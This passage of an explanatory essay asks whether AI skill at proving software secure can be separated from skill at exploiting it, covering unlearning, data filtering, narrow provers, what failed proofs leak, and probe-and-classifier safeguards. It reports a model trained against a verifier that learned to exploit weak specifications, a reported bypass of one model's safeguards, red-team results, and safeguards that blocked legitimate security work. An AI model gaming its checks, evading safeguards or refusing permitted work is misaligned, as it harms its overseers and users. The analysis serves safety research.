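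Nobody seems to have published a score for any of these four on finding or exploiting software flaws. They would probably do badly, but they might also do badly at proving real software safe, so low scores would be weak evidence that the two skills can be separated. Yao points out that most research on AI provers uses mathematical benchmarks. A model that can prove olympiad theorems but can't verify a memory allocator isn't skilled at proving software secure.

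Provers built for Rocq have been tested on problems closer to real software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists eight such systems, which proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their various tests. The researchers instead gave whole lemmas to Claude Code running Opus 4.7, with no special training or prescribed strategy. A program checked each attempt, returned the error messages and allowed up to 30 tries.

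This simple setup proved all 4,257 targeted lemmas in Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. A single Iris lemma can take an expert days. The setup also proved all 318 theorems in a library where earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight. These results show that a general model no longer needs specialization to write difficult proofs about software. They don't show that specialization is useless, because the earlier systems mostly used older and weaker models.

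Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* provides similar evidence. A team of AI agents produced a full machine-checked proof of the theorem in a little under two weeks, using a general-purpose research model rather than a specialist prover. If general models keep outperforming specialized ones, developers will have less reason to build the narrow provers that researchers could use to test the correlation claim. They may still build them to save money. Opus 4.5 cost an average of $13.65 per task in the VeruSAGE-Bench tests, and Yang and colleagues suggest training cheaper models that are equally good at proving.

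Opus 4.7 comes closest to breaking the pattern. It proved every lemma in a very demanding library, yet in *ExploitBench* it did not fully exploit any of the 41 browser-engine flaws. Taken at face value, these results show excellent proof skill and poor exploitation skill.

The gap between Opus 4.7's proof and exploit scores may come partly from how hard the two tests were. The human proofs in Iris have been public for years, so Opus 4.7 may have seen many of them in training. It also worked on one lemma at a time and could use earlier ones, whereas an exploit fails if any step in a long sequence fails. Opus 4.7 still triggered more than half of the flaws, so it has some offensive skill. Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting them, but the Iris test can't show whether it is also the better prover, because Opus 4.7 scored 100%.

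GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model tuned for security, beat GPT-5.5 on *ExploitGym*. If the two models were equally good at writing proofs, that would show that attacking skill can grow without proof skill. OpenAI's published comparison covers security tests, and no matching proof scores seem to be available. Even a clear result would be less useful than it appears, because building a safe prover requires the reverse, proof skill that grows without attacking skill.

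### Does training on one skill improve the other?

An experiment that changes a model's training would be much stronger evidence than any correlation. If training only on proofs made a model better at finding bugs, general ability would be a less likely explanation, particularly if the model's other scores stayed the same.

Tan did the first half of such an experiment by training open models to write verified Dafny programs, rewarding them when the verifier accepted a program. In the first attempt, the share of accepted programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had partly learned to exploit weak specifications, as with the sorting program that returns three zeros. After Tan removed the weak tasks and let the model respond to the verifier's messages over several turns, its success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

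Training against a verifier can teach a model real proof skill, but it can also teach the model to look for gaps between what a specification requires and what its author meant. An attacker does something similar when looking for a requirement that a proof left out, as with IronFleet's repeated requests. Calling Tan's model an attacker would be an overstatement, though, because exploiting a bad specification for a small programming exercise requires no knowledge of security. A stronger model that learned to do this on real systems would be more worrying.

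The second half of the experiment would test the model on bug finding before and after the training. It would also need a control, because any extra practice with code might help. Suppose a model's bug-finding score rises by 10 points after training on proofs, and an identical copy's score rises by 8 points after equally long training on ordinary programming. Only 2 of the 10 points would then be due to the proofs in particular. The reverse experiment, training on bug finding and testing on proofs, would show whether the effect goes both ways.

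No published study seems to compare verification and offense scores across models on real code. The closest evidence is Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, which Anthropic didn't explicitly train. But that skill came from a broad mixture of training, and nobody outside the company can tell how much practice with proofs contributed, if any.

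## Can a developer keep the proving and remove the attacking?

Developers have had to choose what to build and release without knowing whether practice with proofs makes a model better at finding bugs. Some have tried to change what a model can do by altering its training or giving it a narrower job. If that works, it supports the training claim, that a system can be good at proving and bad at attacking even when competent people try to get it to attack. Others have left the model unchanged and controlled what users get from it. That can support only the release claim, because the model still has the skill.

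### Erasing knowledge of attacks

The most direct method is to remove what a model has learned about hacking. In 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues published *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. 1,987 of the questions concern cybersecurity. The paper also introduced RMU, an "unlearning" method that retrains a finished model on two sets of text, one dangerous and one ordinary. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, written h below. RMU adjusts the model to make this sum small:

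‖h_new(dangerous text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h_new(ordinary text) − h_old(ordinary text)‖²

RMU picks the direction u once, at random, and c sets how far to push toward it. The first term therefore replaces the model's internal representation of dangerous text with something close to noise, which leaves little usable information for the later layers. The second term keeps the representation of ordinary text close to the original, and α sets the weight of that term.

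RMU reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the cyber questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But the model also did much worse on that test's introductory questions about computer security, so RMU had removed more than intended. A multiple-choice test also can't show whether a model can find a flaw or write a proof.

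The removal was also shallow. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) found that a little further training brought back most of the knowledge. A model whose knowledge can be restored this easily doesn't satisfy the training claim.

Leaving the material out from the start seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt.

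That exception matters more for software than for biology, because the prompt normally contains the code, including the bug. To see what is wrong with the copy routine, a model only has to know how C converts a negative number to an unsigned integer. A prover needs the same fact, so a filter that removed it would weaken both skills.

A filter could more safely remove material on the later steps of an attack, such as published exploits, malware and advice on avoiding detection, because little of it is useful for proving memory safety. It is unclear whether a model that programs well would work out the technical parts again on its own. Mythos Preview became skilled at exploits without explicit training, but its training data presumably included plenty of writing about them, so its case doesn't show whether a model trained without that material would do the same.

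### What Anthropic tried with Opus 4.7 and Opus 5

Anthropic has tried to limit cyber skill in a leading model, Claude Opus 4.7. In its April 2026 release announcement, the company wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". That wording doesn't establish that the efforts worked. The announcement also doesn't describe the method or include measurements of any loss in coding or proof skill.

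The results are consistent with a partial success. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks, while the blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged its cyber skill to be about the same. Opus 4.7 evidently kept its proof skill, since it proved every targeted lemma in Iris. But it still triggered more than half of the flaws in *ExploitBench*, so the effort didn't remove its offensive skill. To measure what the effort achieved, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained the same way but without the reduction. Opus 4.6 is a poor substitute because cyber skill might have stayed level between the two versions anyway.

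Anthropic chose not to train Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes any cyber skill the model has to general improvement. Anthropic ran the following tests with safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed the target or did worse, about 830 OSS-Fuzz entry points | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Took full control, same entry points | 0 | 4 | 13 |
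| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts, no browser sandbox | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits of V8 flaws | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was almost exactly as good as Mythos 5 at finding a crash but clearly worse at turning a crash into control of the software. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents this gap as a deliberate result of its training. That may be partly right, since Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on several general tests, so a general lack of ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But Mythos 5 may simply be the stronger model on long, difficult tasks of any kind.

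The comparison with Opus 4.8 is more discouraging for developers who hope to limit attack skill simply by not training for it. Without deliberate cyber training, Opus 5 could crash twice the share of targets, and its Firefox exploits rose sixfold. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks. The model completed one attack from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts, and the institute judged it capable of attacking small, weakly secured networks once it was inside. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the institute chose the target and the starting point.

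Opus 5 is therefore evidence against the mildest version of the training claim, that a developer only has to avoid teaching offense. A stronger version, in which the developer filters training data heavily from the start, has not been tested at this scale. That test would need proof scores as well as cyber scores, because a model that lost both skills would be of no use.

### A prover that sees only formulas

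Another approach is to build a system that never becomes a general programmer. The specialist provers for Lean show how its training might work, and that training doesn't require the model to know what a web server is. As Yao explains, the model proposes possible next steps in a proof, a search program tries them and backtracks from dead ends, and the training rewards finished proofs.

A developer could go further and hide the program from the prover. For the copy routine, an ordinary program that uses no AI would produce the verification condition and rename its variables:

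if a ≤ 64 and 0 ≤ b < U(a), then b < 64.

The prover's input would not show that a is the length of some data and b is a position in memory. The prover would return a proof or nothing, and the ordinary program would attach the result to the right line of code. A system like this would contain no knowledge of targets, defenses or networks. Retraining it for offense would require training it on most of computing from scratch, which is much harder than recovering knowledge that an unlearning method has hidden. This makes it the best candidate for establishing the training claim.

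Hiding the program also removes clues. Nothing is missing from the formula above, but for a loop the prover has to invent an invariant, and programmers leave hints about invariants in variable names, function names, comments and documentation. The name "bytes_remaining", for example, strongly suggests that the variable should never be negative and that it falls as another variable rises. A prover that sees only renamed variables has to recover these relations from the logic alone. That may be manageable for a 20-line routine, but it looks very hard for a kernel like xv6, where two experts and a general model designed the intermediate specifications together.

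The developer could put the names and comments back, then add documentation, then examples of similar code. Each addition would probably make the system better at proving real software secure and bring it closer to being a general programmer. Experiments could show at what point the system would become useful and at what point it would become dangerous, but nobody seems to have done them.

An attacker could also combine a narrow prover that is harmless alone with other tools. If the prover's search finds a = −1 and b = 64, the ordinary program can translate these values back into a bug report, and a general model can use the report to develop an attack. The security risk depends on how much the prover adds to the tools an attacker already has, which may be little if general models find the same bugs by reading the code.

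The biggest practical obstacle is that general models already write the largest proofs, so only a concern about misuse or a large saving in cost would lead a company to build a narrow prover. Yao contrasts the specialist provers with systems that give an ordinary language model access to Lean without retraining it. An early example used GPT-4, and a later one used Claude Code. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an expert's surprise that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps independently, although its user still had to act as its "project manager".

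### New programs that come with proofs

A developer could also restrict the AI to writing new programs from a specification and proving that they meet it. The AI would never study code that someone else wrote, so it would get no practice at finding other people's mistakes. GPT-5.4 can already write and prove programs this way for nearly all of the short tasks in one Lean benchmark.

Proving a program secure is easier if you also write it, because you can choose code that is easy to prove. An AI asked for a copy routine could declare n as unsigned from the start, so that checking that n is at most 64 is enough and the proof takes a line or two. It could also write the two-counter loop with a single counter, so that it doesn't have to discover that i = j. An AI could therefore become good at verified programming while staying fairly weak at the awkward cases that are common in old code and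 tend to contain the bugs.

Some of the skill would almost certainly carry over, though. Suppose the AI's first draft of the copy routine uses a signed n. The proof gets stuck, and to fix the draft, the AI has to realize that a negative length passes the check. It would reason the same way about someone else's routine. Programs are rarely right the first time, so an AI that has written a million verified programs has probably diagnosed millions of its own bugs, with a proof checker confirming each repair.

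The transfer may well be incomplete. An AI that works from a specification doesn't have to guess what the code was meant to do, which was the hard part of finding logic bugs in Anthropic's comparison. It also knows the design of code it drafted itself, while old code may contain decades of undocumented decisions. In the programming-contest study, o3-mini solved problems much more often than it refuted wrong answers to them. But the gap could shrink as the projects grow. To extend a verified system of 100,000 lines, the AI has to read and understand a lot of existing code, and it makes little difference if an earlier copy of the same AI wrote it.

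No published study appears to test this kind of transfer. Yao's thesis covers only new programs and ends with a call for harder benchmarks drawn from modern code. A direct test would train a model solely on writing new code with proofs, then ask it to find planted bugs in old libraries. As described earlier, the control would be an identical model given equally long practice at ordinary programming. Without such a test, restricting the training to new code is a reasonable idea, but there is no evidence that it establishes the training claim.

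The training claim doesn't apply if the developer starts with a general model and only restricts its assignments, because the model could already find bugs before anyone told it to write new code.

The restriction also conflicts with the most valuable use of the method, which is replacing old software. In the example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the AI has to read old infrastructure code closely to work out what it was supposed to do. Even if people wrote the specification and the AI never saw the old program, the verified replacement could expose the old program's bugs, because it is a reliable source of correct answers. Whenever the two programs give different answers to the same input, either the old one has a bug or someone changed the intended behavior. Those differences would be as useful to anyone attacking organizations that still run the old version as they are to the people replacing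 it.

### A proof or nothing

The remaining methods leave the AI's skills intact and limit its output. In the strictest version, a user submits a program and a fixed specification, and the service returns either a proof accepted by a checker or no result. It never returns a counterexample, an explanation or attack code. The user can't talk to the model, so they can't ask it for anything else.

Returning nothing still gives information away. Suppose a program has 1,024 functions and exactly one of them is unsafe. The prover never proves an unsafe function safe, but it also fails on 5% of the safe ones. The expected number of unproved functions is:

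1 + 0.05 × 1,023 ≈ 52

An attacker who sees the results can ignore the 972 or so functions with proofs, because the unsafe function must be among the other 52. This shrinks the search about twentyfold, from 1,024 functions to 52.

A better prover gives away more:

| Safe functions the prover fails on | Functions left unproved | The search shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 513 | 2 |
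| 5% | about 52 | 20 |
| 1% | about 11 | 91 |
| 0.1% | about 2 | 506 |

For most of this range, the factor is roughly one divided by the failure rate, so making the service more helpful to honest users also makes its failures more helpful to attackers. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an unproved function has about an even chance of being the unsafe one, which makes the missing proof nearly as useful to an attacker as a bug report.

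The numbers probably overstate the attacker's gain in one respect, because functions that resist proof tend to be long and complicated, and a competent attacker would have looked at those first anyway. But they understate it if the attacker can submit many variations of a question. As the halving example showed, repeated answers of "safe" or "not safe" can eventually pin down the input that triggers a bug. A service that lets users write their own specifications therefore reveals much more to an attacker than one that applies a single fixed rule, such as memory safety, once to each program.

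The service could also give one verdict for the whole program. With a 5% failure rate, it would practically never prove all 1,023 safe functions, so an attacker would learn almost nothing from a missing proof, but the verdict would also be worthless to honest users. Whole-program verdicts become useful only with a much better prover, and then an attacker could again learn something from a missing proof.

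Publishing only the successes helps more, as long as outsiders can't tell which programs the prover attempted. If a library isn't among the 123 that Anthropic announced, Claude may have tried and failed to prove it secure, or may never have tried.

No company seems to offer a proof-or-nothing service to the public. The closest real products return patches and security alerts. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that risk is highest when users can steer the model directly and much lower when they receive only specific outputs. Security companies can therefore build products in which Mythos 5 does a set task in the background. A customer might get a list of suggested patches but could not prompt the model for an exploit.

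Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, works in a similar way. It scans a customer's code and reports each finding with the type of flaw, a severity, a confidence rating and a suggested patch, which a person must approve. The report tells the customer far more than a missing proof would, since a patch shows exactly where the flaw is, and models in *ExploitBench* built exploits from that starting point. Anthropic limits the danger by having the product scan only code that the customer owns, so the protection depends on who receives the finding and what they can reach with it rather than on withholding detail.

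### Who should see the failures?

The people who maintain the code have to see the explanations of failed proofs, or the bug will stay. If the maintainer of the 1,024 functions receives only 972 proofs, 52 functions still need inspection. With an explanation of each failure, the maintainer could quickly tell the one real bug from failures caused by missing invariants or the prover's limits. A service that hides these explanations from everyone protects nobody, because attackers have other ways to find the bug, while the maintainer may be a volunteer with no time to look.

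So the sensible arrangement is to publish the proofs and send the failures privately to the maintainers. Its weak point is the delay before the maintainers fix the flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic's scan of 281 open-source projects with Mythos Preview produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. By May 22, 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed about 91%. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and made 97 fixes, or about one for every 16 reports. Many of the reports were presumably recent, but attackers would badly like to steal a private list of real, unfixed flaws, and the list grows whenever flaws are found faster than they are fixed.

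Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check what a company says it has found. To address this, Anthropic posts a hash of each finding in a public ledger, according to its *About this dashboard*. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and nobody can practically reconstruct a long, unpredictable text from it. When Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can calculate the report's hash and confirm that it matches the earlier entry, which shows that Anthropic had the finding when it posted the hash.

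A proof service could do the same with its failures, but it would need to add a long random number to each sentence, such as "function 713 is unproved", before hashing it. Otherwise, an attacker could hash all 1,024 possible sentences and look for matches. The service would keep the number secret until the code is fixed, or until a deadline if the maintainer never responds, and then publish it with the sentence.

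### One model with two sets of safeguards

Developers most often control who may use a model for what. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos.

The safeguards on Opus 5, which closely resemble Fable's, work in two stages. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation. If the probe detects signs of harmful cyber work, it passes the conversation to a second language model trained to decide whether to block it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the older Opus 4.8 answers cybersecurity requests blocked on Fable 5.2.

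The safeguards have a large effect on ordinary use. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* cites Anthropic's results for the first version of the pair, released in June 2026. Mythos 5 succeeded on 88.4% of the Firefox exploit trials and Fable 5 on none. Since both are the same model, the whole difference comes from the safeguards, and the figures are not evidence for the training claim. Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's offensive skill, and anyone who stole the model would get that skill without the safeguards, whereas a narrow prover would be of limited use to a thief.

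The release claim depends on how well the safeguards withstand people who try hard to defeat them, and the record is mixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that someone found a way past Fable 5's safeguards soon after its launch, which led the US government to impose export controls. Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases.

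Anthropic and three outside groups then tested the safeguards on Opus 5. In Anthropic's test, an AI attacker without safeguards had 400 calls per task to get help with jobs such as building ransomware, and it rarely succeeded. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. The other two groups completed none. These are good results, but a government or criminal group could spend far more than 100 hours, and one working method can spread quickly.

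OpenAI also restricts access by user. Yao notes that OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cybersecurity and expanded its safeguards under its Trusted Access for Cyber program. OpenAI now offers GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved users. GPT-5.5-Cyber was adapted to security work, and if GPT-5.6-Cyber is too, the public and restricted models may differ somewhat in skill as well as in permissions, unlike in the Claude arrangement. Even so, the public GPT-5.6 Sol was already a capable attacker when OpenAI tested it without safeguards.

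Access rules also have to account for cheaper models. On Anthropic's test of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%. Restricting only the strongest model would therefore withhold fairly little bug-finding skill.

### Do the safeguards block honest verification?

The safeguards block some honest work, though the published figures don't show how much of it is formal verification. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate must have been much higher for people who work on software security, since most sessions don't involve security.

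Anthropic has since loosened the rules. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. In early tests, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, and Anthropic says protection is as strong as before. The reduction suggests that many of the earlier blocks stopped legitimate work, or at least work Anthropic no longer considers worth stopping.

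The largest change was to let every user of Opus 5 search for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic reasoned that finding bugs is a normal part of writing secure software. The classifiers still block exploit writing, penetration testing and searches for flaws in compiled programs. So Anthropic puts the main barrier between finding a flaw and exploiting it. At least in source code, it doesn't try to separate proving from bug finding, which is the part of offense most closely tied to proving.

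Anthropic's rule about compiled programs could cause trouble for verifiers. It allows bug hunting in source code because defenders usually have the source, and blocks it in compiled code because attackers often lack it. But the strongest proofs of 2026, including those for the 123 libraries and for Signal, are about compiled code. When a real bug blocks such a proof, the prover has found a flaw in a compiled program. A classifier might label this work as verification, especially if the source code is also present, or it might stop the session when the proof is most useful.

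Anthropic could run its safeguards on transcripts from its own library project and count how often they would have interrupted Claude. The Opus 5 system card reports block rates for vulnerability finding and defensive coding but has no separate figure for proofs. For now, a verifier who runs into blocks can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some restrictions for approved organizations. Lifting them gives the verifier more freedom both to prove compiled code safe and to look for its flaws.
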